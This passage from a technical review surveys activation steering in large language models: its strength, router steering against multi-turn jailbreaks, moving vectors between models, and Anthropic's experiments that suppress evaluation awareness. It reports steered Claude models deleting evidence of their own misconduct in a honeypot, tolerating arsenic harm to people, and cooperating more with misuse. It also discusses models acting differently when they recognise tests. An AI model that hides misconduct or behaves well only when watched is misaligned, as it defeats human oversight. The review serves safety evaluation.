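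This result makes it more plausible that the Llama 2 study used too little steering strength on its largest model, Llama 2 70B, where the fitted effect was only about 8 percentage points. Here, a model of the same size moved across nearly the whole scale when steered at a range of strengths. However, the models and behaviours differ, and a behaviour that the model already shows 40% of the time is probably easy to move in both directions.

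The researcher ran a second experiment that removed the direction instead of adding it. The researcher subtracted the residual stream's component along v at every layer, because later layers might rebuild it if only one layer were changed. Clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 on one half of the prompts and from 23 to 5 out of 50 on the other. When a random direction was removed instead, the counts were 19 and 23. The vectors from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so they did not depend only on the particular prompts used.

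The random control covers only removal, although the abstract mentions it directly after both results. Nobody added a random vector of length 12 to see whether it would also produce clarifying questions. General disruption is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the rate fell steadily with steering in one direction and rose steadily in the other. Adding a random vector would still show how much of the rise to 86% depends on the vector's content.

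### Accuracy gains from steering a few numbers

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AUSteer, a method that changes at most 100 individual activation values inside the model's attention or feed-forward blocks, rather than making a large change to the whole residual stream. It selects values that are consistently higher, or consistently lower, when the model reads a correct answer than when it reads an incorrect one. It multiplies each selected value by a factor, so the size of the change depends on the current activation.

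Feng and colleagues tested AUSteer on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and on Llama-3.3-70B compressed to 4 bits per weight. The table compares the accuracy gains with those for Llama 2 7B, for which it uses the version of AUSteer that steers feed-forward blocks. The percentages in brackets are the share of the unsteered model's errors that steering removed.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.3-70B, 4-bit |
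|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 5.1 points (17%) | 1.9 points (14%) | 1.1 points (11%) |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 12.0 points (41%) | 4.4 points (67%) | 0.6 points (43%) |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 2.4 points (5%) | 1.2 points (3%) | 1.8 points (8%) |

The gains in percentage points are smaller in both larger models. But these models made fewer mistakes to begin with, and the share of errors removed does not consistently decline. Some of the differences are tiny. For example, the 0.6-point gain on COPA is three questions out of 500.

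These results show that steering can still have a small benefit in a heavily compressed 70B model, but they provide little evidence about character traits. Feng and colleagues compared the two larger models only with their unsteered versions, but they included a random control for Gemma 2 9B. In that test, steering randomly selected numbers gave an average accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 84.0% for AUSteer.

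### How a mixture-of-experts design changes steering

Most of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, so results from models that use all their weights for every token may not carry over directly. In a typical design, each expert is a separate feed-forward network. For every token, the router multiplies the incoming activations u by a matrix W to get one score per expert:

g = Wu

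Only the k experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. DeepSeek-V3 selects 8 of 256 experts and Kimi K2 selects 8 of 384. Some designs, including DeepSeek's, also have shared experts that process every token.

A steering vector added to the residual stream of a mixture-of-experts model also reaches the router. If it changes the router's input by d, the expert scores change by Wd, where W is the router's weight matrix. Suppose the last expert selected has a score of 2.0 and the next one has 1.9. If the vector raises the second score by 0.2 and leaves the first unchanged, the second expert replaces the first. The vector then changes both the activations and which weights process them. A slightly larger coefficient usually has a slightly larger effect in a model without a router, but with a router the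 effect may jump when an expert crosses the cutoff.

Ordinary steering can still work in mixture-of-experts models. Zeng and colleagues' persona vectors amplified 18 traits in one such model, gpt-oss-20b, but none of the experiments covered here measured how much of such an effect comes from changed routing.

In *MASCing*, te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered the router itself in seven mixture-of-experts models. They first trained a small network to predict from the router scores whether a model would show a certain behaviour. They then searched for changes to the scores that would alter this prediction, with a penalty for changing many experts, and discarded the smallest changes. The remaining values form a fixed mask S, which they add while the model reads the prompt:

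g′ = g + ασS

Here σ is the standard deviation of the router scores at that layer. It adjusts the push to the layer's normal scale, much as the length of the residual stream does in relative strength.

The main test used jailbreaks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. On average, the models withstood 52.5% of these conversations without steering and 83.9% with it. Steering also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 3.3 percentage points and lowered accuracy on three capability tests by an average of 3.8 points. Against an attacker that knew about the defence and adapted its messages, steering raised the share of conversations that three of the models withstood from 30.7% to 74.3%. These figures are more reliable in one respect than those for activation capping, since te Lintelo and colleagues chose their settings on one set of prompts and reported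 results on another.

A control experiment tested whether the choice of experts mattered by randomly reassigning the mask's values to other experts. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the original mask raised the defence rate from 47.2% to 89.2%, while the shuffled masks lowered it to between 41.1% and 45.7%. Phi-3.5-MoE showed the same pattern. The benefit therefore depends on which experts the mask targets, rather than on disturbing the router in general.

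The usable range was narrow. In another test, te Lintelo and colleagues steered Qwen3-30B-A3B to avoid taking sides on political questions:

- Up to a coefficient of 0.75, steering had almost no effect, and the model took no position on about 21% of questions.
- At 1.25, it took no position on 90.8%.
- At 1.5, it also declined 50 percentage points more of the harmless questions on other subjects.

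The largest usable coefficient was therefore less than twice the smallest. Te Lintelo and colleagues attribute this to the cutoff in expert selection. A good mask pushes certain experts over the cutoff only for relevant prompts, whereas a mask that is too strong selects or excludes them for almost every token. In the jailbreak test, Phi-3.5-MoE broke down at a coefficient of 1.5, while Qwen3-30B-A3B kept improving up to 1.75 and broke down at 2.

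The number of experts selected per token may also affect how much accuracy is lost. The two largest losses, 5.3 and 5.2 points, were in Mixtral and Phi-3.5-MoE, which select only two experts per token. Replacing one changes half of the selected experts, compared with an eighth in Qwen3-30B-A3B. If this explains the larger losses, a single replacement should reduce accuracy less in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which also select eight. However, the models in *MASCing* had at most 128 experts per layer, so the results don't show how wide the usable range would be with DeepSeek-V3's 256 or Kimi K2's 384.

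### Steering a model split across several chips

Very large models are also harder to run with access to their activations. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama-3.1-70B take up 140 GB, nearly three times the memory of a 48 GB GPU. Engineers therefore use tensor parallelism, which splits each large weight matrix across several GPUs. The GPUs exchange partial results as the model runs, and the software discards most activations once it no longer needs them. A steering tool written for a single GPU may therefore have access to only part of an activation vector, or none of it.

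*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* describes a system that records and changes activations inside this split computation. On four 48 GB cards, the system ran Llama-3.1-70B at about 20 tokens per second while recording activations at every layer. The paper claims the system is about 41 times faster than an earlier tool, but this comparison used the 8B model. The earlier tool ran at 0.6 tokens per second because it repeated the computation for each layer.

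Recording takes much more memory than steering. For a text of 1,500 tokens, a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide and 80 layers, one type of activation comes to

1,500 × 8,192 × 80 ≈ 983 million numbers

or about 2 GB at 2 bytes each. Recording the attention, feed-forward and layer outputs takes about 5.9 GB. A steering vector for one layer has only 8,192 numbers, so adding it costs almost nothing once the software can reach the right point in the computation.

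The paper's steering results warrant more caution. It reports a clear response at layer 35 of Llama-3.1-70B, where the tendency to choose the target answer rose by about 0.7 for each unit of the steering coefficient. But it also lists results for layers 35 and 62 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has only 32 layers. The caption of one speed table still contains an instruction to replace dummy values with measured results, and the text and another table give different times for the same 70B run, 75 and 61.3 seconds. The paper plausibly shows that steering a split 70B model is feasible, but its exact figures are poor evidence of how well large models respond to steering.

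The hardware requirement grows quickly above this size. At 2 bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's weights alone would fill 28 cards of 48 GB, and Kimi K2's would fill 44. Storing the weights in 1 byte each would halve these numbers. The mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but not memory, because the router may select any expert for the next token. Kimi K2 uses only 32.6 billion parameters per token, but all 1.04 trillion have to be available.

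A downloaded model also differs from the version a company serves to users, which may run on modified software. *From Behavior to Mechanism* compared its own unsteered Llama-3.3-70B responses with those from a commercial host. Of 50 pairs, 48 received the same label, so the difference hardly mattered for the behaviour it tested.

### Beyond 70 billion parameters

Llama-3.3-70B is the largest model in these experiments whose behaviour researchers changed with a steering vector under reasonably careful conditions. They found a consistent response across a range of steering strengths, used a random control when removing the direction, and measured capability under activation capping, but no single study did all three. Hunyuan-A13B, one of the models in *MASCing*, is slightly larger, with about 80 billion total parameters and 13 billion active per token, but the intervention there changed the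 router scores rather than the residual stream.

Researchers can intervene on the activations of models with more than 70 billion parameters. Lederman and Mahowald injected vectors into Llama 3.1 405B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-235B for their detection tests, but they included layers at which most answers were incoherent. Their results therefore don't show that researchers can control a trait such as sycophancy in models of this size while keeping the output usable. DeepSeek-R1's open weights would also allow steering, but *From Behavior to Mechanism* tested the model only with prompts.

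The missing random-vector controls would matter most in safety tests. Te Lintelo and colleagues mention reducing evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as one use of steering vectors. The aim is to see how the model behaves without that awareness, but adding a large vector in almost any direction might stop the model from mentioning the test or make it behave worse. If random vectors of equal length have the same effect, the steered behaviour is weak evidence of what the model would do in real use.

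## Moving steering vectors from a small model to a larger one

The experiments described so far mostly extracted a new vector for each model. Researchers can instead find a vector in a small model, where experiments take less compute, and convert it for a larger one. Copying the numbers doesn't work because the models usually differ in width. The residual stream has 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, for example. Even if two models had the same width, they would learn different coordinates, so the 500th entry in one would have no particular relation to the 500th entry in the other.

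### The transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that a simple conversion exists between models that share a tokenizer and training data. Their reasoning is that such models learn much the same features, and that each model stores them in its own projection of a shared space. If so, an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed offset) should turn one model's residual stream into the other's:

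h_large ≈ A·h_small + b

To fit A and b, the researcher runs both models on the same text, records the residual stream at one layer of each, and finds the values that minimise the average error. The steering vector then becomes A·v. The offset b cancels because v is a difference between two averages, written here as h₊ and h₋:

(A·h₊ + b) − (A·h₋ + b) = A·(h₊ − h₋) = A·v

Suppose the small model has a width of 2, the large one has a width of 3, and A has the rows (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The vector v = (1, −1) becomes:

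- 1×1 + 0×(−1) = 1
- 0×1 + 2×(−1) = −2
- 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0

The carried vector is (1, −2, 0). Its length is about 2.2, compared with 1.4 for the original, so the researcher has to choose a new coefficient. This matrix only produces vectors at right angles to (2, 1, −2), so no vector carried over with it can steer the large model along that direction. Likewise, vectors carried from Gemma 2 2B can span at most 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions in the 9B model.

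Bello and colleagues' formula for the transferred vector, A·v + b, keeps the offset b. If their code does the same, it adds the same b to every transferred vector, whatever behaviour the vector is meant to steer.

Their direct evidence for a shared feature space is weak, and their steering tests are more informative. They took 16,384 SAE feature vectors from each Gemma model and predicted the 2B set from the 9B set with a linear fit, which left a total error of about 114. If each feature vector has length 1, as is usual for SAEs, the set has a norm of √16,384 = 128, so the fit explained only about 21% of the squared norm. A fit with 3,584 predictors and 16,384 examples would explain about 22% by chance. Random matrices gave larger errors, but that comparison means little unless the random matrices' entries were as small as those of the feature vectors.

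### Tests on Gemma 2

Bello and colleagues fitted their maps on 10 million tokens of text. For the chat models, a third of that text came from real conversations. In an informal demonstration, they transferred SAE features for capital letters, dogs and French from the 2B model to the 9B.

Their refusal test worked in both directions. They built a vector from 128 harmless and 128 harmful instructions, added it while the models answered harmful requests, and had GPT-4.1 mark each answer as harmless or harmful. The carried vectors reduced refusals about as much as vectors extracted from the target model itself. But each refusal rate is based on only 15 answers per steering strength. Near a 50% refusal rate, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 15), or about 13 percentage points. At any one strength, the refusal rates for the two kinds of vector would have to differ by roughly 35 points for the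 test to detect the difference reliably.

The second test used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as corrigibility and narcissism. For each question, the researchers measured how strongly the 9B model preferred one answer under native steering and under carried steering. The average correlation ranged from 0.73 for short-sighted reward seeking to 0.98 for the belief that no humans are watching. These correlations probably overstate the agreement, because a model prefers some answers much more strongly than others before any steering, so two vectors that did very little would also produce a high correlation. Bello and colleagues did not report results for a random vector sent through the same map, which would have shown how much of the agreement depended on the vector's content.

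*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) found less consistent results on the same pair of models. The researchers made language vectors by subtracting average activations on English text from those on a translation, then tested whether the vectors changed the language of the model's answers. Transferred vectors worked on average, but individual languages fell into two groups, with some vectors working about as well as native ones and others hardly working at all. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for general formatting instructions had weaker effects.

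Chen and colleagues also measured how much information the map loses. They ran text through the first part of one model, converted the activations, and ran the result through the rest of the other model. When they converted from 2B to 9B, the prediction loss was 39% higher than the 9B model's own. In the opposite direction, it was only 8% higher than the 2B model's own. A small model's activations evidently lack some of the information the larger model uses.

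### Which layers to connect

The map has to connect a layer in the small model to a layer in the large one. Bello and colleagues describe choosing layers at similar relative depth, but their training settings list layer 20 for both Gemma models. That is about 77% of the way through the 26-layer 2B model and 48% of the way through the 42-layer 9B model. Chen and colleagues instead chose the large model's layer by how closely its activations correlated with the small model's. This matched the small model's layer 20 to the large model's layer 33, which is 79% of the way through.

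Matching each target layer to a single source layer may be too simple. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to reconstruct each target layer's activations from a weighted mixture of source layers. Across 42 pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, it reconstructed activations better than pairing layers by relative depth did. Each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers. The learned maps also transferred steering vectors and probes better than the alternatives. Matching by relative depth is therefore a reasonable default but not the best available method.

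### The text used to fit the map

The largest comparison shows that the choice of text can matter more than the difference in model size. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, carried refusal vectors between 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted the maps by ridge regression, which penalises large entries in A, and added each vector while the target model answered harmless prompts. They then calculated:

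recovery = (refusal rate with carried vector − unsteered rate) / (refusal rate with native vector − unsteered rate)

If a native vector raised refusals from 0% to 80% and a carried one raised them to 40%, recovery would be 50%.

| Text used to fit the map | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Maths word problems only | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% |
| Ordinary questions plus harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets | 88% |
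| Ordinary questions plus harmful and harmless prompts from the same datasets | 102% |
| Control: random vector sent through the ordinary-question map | 0% |

When the fitting data included harmful and harmless prompts, a vector from Llama 3.2 1B steered Llama 3.1 70B with 101% recovery, and a vector from the 70B model steered the 1B model with 96% recovery. Recovery was the same within and across model families. Using 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts was enough to reach 102% recovery.

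The reason is that a map can't be learned for directions along which the training data don't vary. In the earlier example, suppose the second entry of h_small was always 0 in the paired text. The data would contain no information about the second column of A, so ridge regression would set it to zero. The vector (1, −1) would then become (1, 0, 1) instead of (1, −2, 0), a very different push. Armstrong and colleagues calculate a coverage score, from 0 to 1, that measures how much of a vector lies along directions in which the data vary. For this vector, it would be about 0.71. Across more than 16,000 runs with refusal and other vectors, higher coverage was associated with higher recovery.

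Perfect recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Fitting the map on harmful and harmless prompts means recording the target's activations on both kinds, and the difference between their averages is already the target's own refusal vector. A map that fits those activations closely will largely reproduce that vector. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the same prompts can be used to rebuild a refusal vector in the target. The 54% from ordinary questions is better evidence that models of different sizes represent refusal in corresponding ways, because that map used no prompts chosen to separate harmful from harmless requests.

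The result also raises a question about *PRISM* (2026), which fits its map between a small model and a larger one in the same family on benign inputs only. If benign text barely varies along the direction for a harmful behaviour, a vector for that behaviour may lose much of its effect when mapped to the larger model.

### Transfer between families, and some failures

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested transfer between an 8B Llama, a 9B Qwen and a 12B Gemma model, using maps fitted only on neutral Wikipedia text. For each target, they compared native and transferred vectors at strengths that changed predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so that differences in effect would not simply reflect stronger steering. Transferred vectors had 44% to 93% of the native effect for truthfulness and sentiment, and 30% to 79% for admitting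 ignorance on questions where the target's wrong answers were uncertain. Some of this loss may come from the maps, which fitted the test material less well than neutral text.

A steering vector moved from another model can work without resembling the target model's own vector. The two sentiment vectors moved into Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, yet they had about 70% of its steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker think much of Gemma's own vector lies along directions unrelated to sentiment. Successful steering with a moved vector therefore doesn't show that the two models use the same vector in different coordinates.

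Using a vector to read a trait needs a different conversion from using it to steer. A probe w gives the small model's activations the score w·h_small. To apply it to the large model, the researcher fits a second map, C, from large to small and substitutes:

w·(C·h_large + c) = (Cᵀw)·h_large + constant

The carried probe is therefore Cᵀw, not A·w, which is the rule for steering vectors. Probes carried with Cᵀ kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. With the steering rule, every probe carried into Gemma kept less than a fifth of it. A persona vector may therefore need different carried versions for steering and monitoring.

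Other attempts have failed or given mixed results. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Syed (2026) mapped a misalignment direction across four model families and found that it changed behaviour, but random directions, used as a control, changed it about as much. They also report that Agarwal (2026) found worse transfer in models below about 1.7 billion parameters, though Armstrong and colleagues saw no such decline for refusal in their own smallest target models, which had 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

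In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues transferred vectors for refusal and backdoor removal between models of up to 3 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. They fitted their maps on each task's own data and mainly used autoencoders, neural networks that can learn nonlinear relationships. Bello and colleagues describe the paper's results for affine maps as mixed or negative. Armstrong's coverage result is evidence against blaming the affine form in general, but refusal may be unusually easy to transfer.

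### From 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

The largest target in these experiments is Qwen3-235B-A22B, which uses 22 billion parameters per token. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steered it with a vector from Qwen3-1.7B that shortens step-by-step reasoning. Vitenko built the vector with two networks, one trained to describe activations in words and the other to turn descriptions back into activations. The small model was about to express self-doubt at 35 points in one solution. At each point, he edited the description so that it predicted the next step instead, then averaged the resulting changes in activation.

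He then added this vector to three larger models at about 71% of their depth, applying it at paragraph breaks during reasoning and tuning its strength for each model.

| Model | Relative strength | Tokens saved on 400 maths questions | Accuracy change on those questions (points) | Accuracy change on competition problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (source) | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
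| Qwen3-8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

Random vectors sent through the same maps made the answers 3.5% to 7.2% longer, so neither the map nor the size of the added vector explains the shorter answers. This is a stricter control than drawing random vectors directly in the target model, because mapped vectors are more likely to lie along directions that model uses.

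The experiment demonstrates controlled steering well beyond 70 billion parameters, though for a narrow behaviour. The range of usable steering strengths may have been small in the largest model, which hit the token limit in 39% of attempts at a strength of 2. The experiment can't test whether a large reasoning model resists steering, because this vector suppresses the kind of self-correction that resistance depends on.

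It also doesn't show how much of the native effect survives at 235 billion parameters, because Vitenko built no native vector for a model of that size. On the 8B model, he did compare native and transferred vectors, both built with the ordinary difference-of-means method. The native vector saved 26.7% of tokens, and the one transferred from the 1.7B model saved 22.0%, about four-fifths as much.

### What transfer saves

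Fitting a map requires activations from the target model, and anyone who has those can usually extract a steering vector from that model directly. Some methods fit the map from the models' word vectors instead. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) used this approach to move a steering matrix from GPT2-large to models with 124 million to 6 billion parameters, and *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used it to move vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. These methods don't need paired activations, but they do need part of the target's weights. Adding the vector also requires access to the target's activations, so an outsider can't steer a closed model with either kind of method.

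Transferring an ordinary difference-of-means vector saves little work, because the researcher still has to choose a layer, tune the strength and check for side effects in the larger model. Transfer saves more when the original tool took a lot of computation to make. Vitenko avoided training new description networks for each larger Qwen model. Chen and colleagues used a small Pythia model's SAE as the starting point for a larger Pythia model's, which cut the computation needed to reach a given quality by 30% to 50%. Transfer can also save labelled examples. Armstrong and colleagues transferred a direction for scoring which of several answers is correct, and it achieved 88% to 98% of the native direction's accuracy gain without any labels from the target.

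Transfer might also help with models that, like gpt-oss-20b, refuse to produce the examples needed to extract a persona vector. A developer could extract the vector from a more compliant small model and map it to the target model, which only has to process text while the map is being fitted. These studies did not test this use. The refusal results suggest that a map fitted on ordinary text might lose about half the effect, and that including text showing the trait would work better.

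## What developers report from steering their own closed models

Developers can steer their own closed models because they hold the weights. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which the company reports its tests of each new Claude model. In several of these cards, Anthropic describes roughly the same experiment, in which it suppresses a model's evaluation awareness and checks whether the model then behaves worse. Anthropic changed the vectors, strengths and test scenarios from card to card, so the results cannot be compared cleanly between models.

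### Early results from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o

In 2024 Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with SAE features. When researchers strongly amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers and described itself as the bridge. The company briefly let the public talk to this version. The experiment was an early sign that steering works in a commercial model, although steering toward a topic is probably easier than steering toward a character trait.

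For a 2025 study, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, which made it misbehave on unrelated subjects too. They traced much of this change to SAE features for characters, including one for a toxic persona. Adding that feature to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced them. Anthropic's persona vectors had the same two effects in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

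### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only because of the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an attempt to measure this effect. The researchers first compared the final model with a copy saved partway through training. In scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, several SAE features related to fake or fictional content were much more active in the final model. The final model was also more likely to say that it was being tested.

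The researchers then picked 14 vectors that might represent this awareness:

- Four were the SAE features that had become more active, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".
- Six were other SAE features, such as "living in a simulation or dream".
- Four were contrastive vectors, each from a single pair of prompts. One pair described the Assistant as an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, or simply as an AI having a conversation with a user.

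The developers subtracted one vector at a time at every token. The SAE feature vectors all had the same length, a fixed multiple of the residual stream's average norm. The contrastive vectors differed in length and were all multiplied by the same coefficient, so some changed the activations more than others.

The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios in which the model seems to be unobserved and has a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 said in more than 80% of them that it was being tested.

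| Condition | Misaligned actions on the honeypots |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, no steering | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, random SAE features subtracted | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, most awareness vectors subtracted | 0–5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, most effective awareness vectors subtracted | 8–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no steering | about 11% |

Every awareness vector made the model mention testing significantly less often. The random features did so too, but to a smaller degree.

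The random control is fairly strong for the SAE features. If all ten random features were tested on all 100 prompts, none of those 1,000 steered runs produced a misaligned action, so disruption alone is unlikely to explain a result of 8 or 9 in 100. The control is weaker for the contrastive vectors because the random features matched only the SAE features in length. Some contrastive vectors may have caused more misbehaviour partly because they were longer.

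Anthropic points out that even the most effective vectors left Sonnet 4.5 no worse than Sonnet 4, but the test used too few prompts to distinguish the steered model from its predecessor. With 100 prompts, an observed rate of 9% is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 16%.

In one honeypot, the model played a company's AI assistant that had been sharing confidential techniques with students, and a maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without leaving a log. Without steering, the model refused to delete anything and did not mention a test. When Anthropic subtracted the "testing versus conversation" vector, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that a model can recognise a test without saying so and act differently because of it. However, the steered model didn't reason aloud about the deletion, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves without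 steering. Anthropic acknowledges that subtracting the vector may simply have degraded the model's reasoning.

### How the effect varied between tests

The effect of steering depended heavily on the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unsteered model always mentioned testing and never misbehaved. Steering made it misbehave in one or a few of the 50, whereas Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40%. In scenarios about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing only 10% of the time, and no vector made it misbehave.

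The earlier snapshot was easier to push into bad behaviour. Almost every vector stopped it from mentioning testing, and some raised its rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's. If the final model's good behaviour came entirely from recognising tests, suppressing that recognition should have made it behave about as badly as the snapshot. It still behaved better, which supports Anthropic's view that later training also improved the model in ways unrelated to evaluation awareness.

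The researchers also steered the model during automated behavioural audits, in which another model sets up a scenario over many turns and flags misaligned behaviour. They had to use weaker steering because the strength used in the honeypots degraded these longer conversations. In one audit, Sonnet 4.5 managed a mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Unsteered, it identified the scenario as a test and declined to take part. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature subtracted, it kept production going while people downstream fell ill from arsenic, and called the harm "a manageable trade-off".

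Across 50 audit prompts, the strongest awareness vectors increased concerning behaviour significantly more than random features did. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

A vector for evaluation awareness might also contain something about ethics. Subtracting it would then directly make the model less ethical, regardless of the model's evaluation awareness. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out.

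The researchers also tested, without steering, whether the four features that had grown during training predicted the earlier snapshot's behaviour. They sampled ten of its responses to each honeypot. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the features distinguished good from bad behaviour only slightly better than chance. Subtracting a feature can therefore change what the model does even though the feature's normal variation explains little of its behaviour. The effect of such a large artificial change doesn't show how much the feature matters in normal use.

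### Opus 4.5 and the problem of random vectors

Before training Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed environments that it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness. Unlike Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 never trained on prompts that resembled honeypots, but it still mentioned tests about as often.

For this model, the researchers steered at the middle layer and set the added vector to 0.25 times the average norm of the residual stream there. They describe this as roughly the highest strength that kept garbled or otherwise strange output negligible. A vector of that size at right angles to the stream would turn it by arctan(0.25), or about 14 degrees.

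In the audits, suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased misaligned behaviour, but so did subtracting random SAE features, to a lesser degree. Anthropic concluded that some of the effect, though probably not all, came from pushing the model into unfamiliar activations. In the steered transcripts, the model did slightly more of the mildly concerning things it already did, but showed no new kinds of extreme misbehaviour.

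The other tests were mixed:

- On a blackmail scenario, some awareness vectors slightly increased misaligned actions and random features did not.
- On scenarios about research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, steering changed nothing.
- On tests of sycophancy and of resistance to deceiving users, several vectors made the model worse and some made it better. Random vectors sometimes caused changes just as large.

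Without the random vectors for comparison, a reader could have taken all of these changes as evidence that Opus 4.5 behaves well only when observed. Audit scores may be especially easy to shift because they reflect small changes in tone and judgement, while a honeypot mostly measures whether the model took a clearly wrong action.

Anthropic judged the effect of evaluation awareness to be noticeably weaker in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5, but warned that the two experiments were not directly comparable. The change in training, the new vectors and the fixed steering strength could each plausibly explain the difference, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

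### Opus 4.6 and the vector that worked

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the SAE features and used four contrastive vectors, steering all layers simultaneously. The researchers applied the same scaling factor to every layer, chosen so that a strength of 1.0 matched the average activation norm at the middle layer. They used a strength of 0.1, again about the highest they could use without degrading the output.

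The researchers also improved the random control by building its vectors from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. They built the awareness vectors with the same procedure, so the control vectors are a closer match than SAE features picked at random.

In the audits, only the "testing versus conversation" vector had a clear effect, while the other three vectors and the random controls did much less. Subtracting it raised misaligned behaviour above the unsteered rates of Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but not above Sonnet 4.5's. In scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes, the rate of misaligned actions stayed near zero under every vector, even when the model mentioned testing far less often.

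This vector did best, which is odd because it comes from one pair of sentences, while two of the others average over many system prompts that indicate either a test or real use. In small models, averaging over many pairs usually makes a vector less noisy and more effective. This vector may have done best because subtracting "testing versus conversation" also pushes the model towards "having a conversation with a user", and so towards doing what a user asks. The largest increases were in cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts, which fits this explanation and a loss of evaluation awareness equally well. Testing a vector that contrasts conversation with another ordinary activity, without mentioning testing, would help separate the two explanations.

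Anthropic raises the alternative possibility that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse. A real request for help with a crime might trigger the same suspicion as a staged one. Suppressing that suspicion would then remove a defence that works in deployment, so tests of the steered model would overstate how dangerous the deployed model is.

### How much awareness remains after steering

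A steered model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them. Anthropic checked this in Opus 4.6 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. They applied it to 50 random tokens from each response in the blackmail test and counted the response as aware if any description mentioned being evaluated. Steering nearly eliminated stated awareness and substantially reduced unstated awareness, but Anthropic reports that the rate of unstated awareness remained fairly high.

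The counting rule probably inflates that rate. Suppose the oracle wrongly mentions evaluation at 2% of tokens and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in 50 tokens is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

so 64% of responses would count as aware even if none were. The blackmail scenario is also one of the less realistic tests, and a good description of its text might mention contrived circumstances anyway. The drop under steering is more informative than the level, since the same rule applied before and after.

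If awareness can persist without appearing in the text, a low rate of stated awareness is weaker evidence about newer models. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the card, thezvi agrees with Anthropic that evaluation awareness was not yet distorting the results much, but predicts that future Opus models will distinguish tests from real use more accurately while mentioning it less.

### Mythos Preview

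The Claude Mythos Preview card repeats the method from Opus 4.6 on an early version of the model, with all layers steered at a strength of 0.1 and neutral sentence pairs as controls. An automated pipeline wrote the prompts for three new vectors. These contrast agents that do and don't recognise a test, monitored and unmonitored output, and agents that do and don't behave differently when observed.

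Anthropic states that suppressing any of the three awareness vectors in Mythos Preview moderately increased misaligned behaviour, although the steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Later in the same account, Anthropic reports smaller or non-significant effects for "the other" awareness vectors. This wording is close to a passage in the Opus 4.6 card, where only one vector had worked, and it leaves unclear whether all three were about equally effective in Mythos Preview.

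Cooperation with misuse again increased the most. Deception scores rose slightly, but this came from small changes in ratings, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 even with steering.

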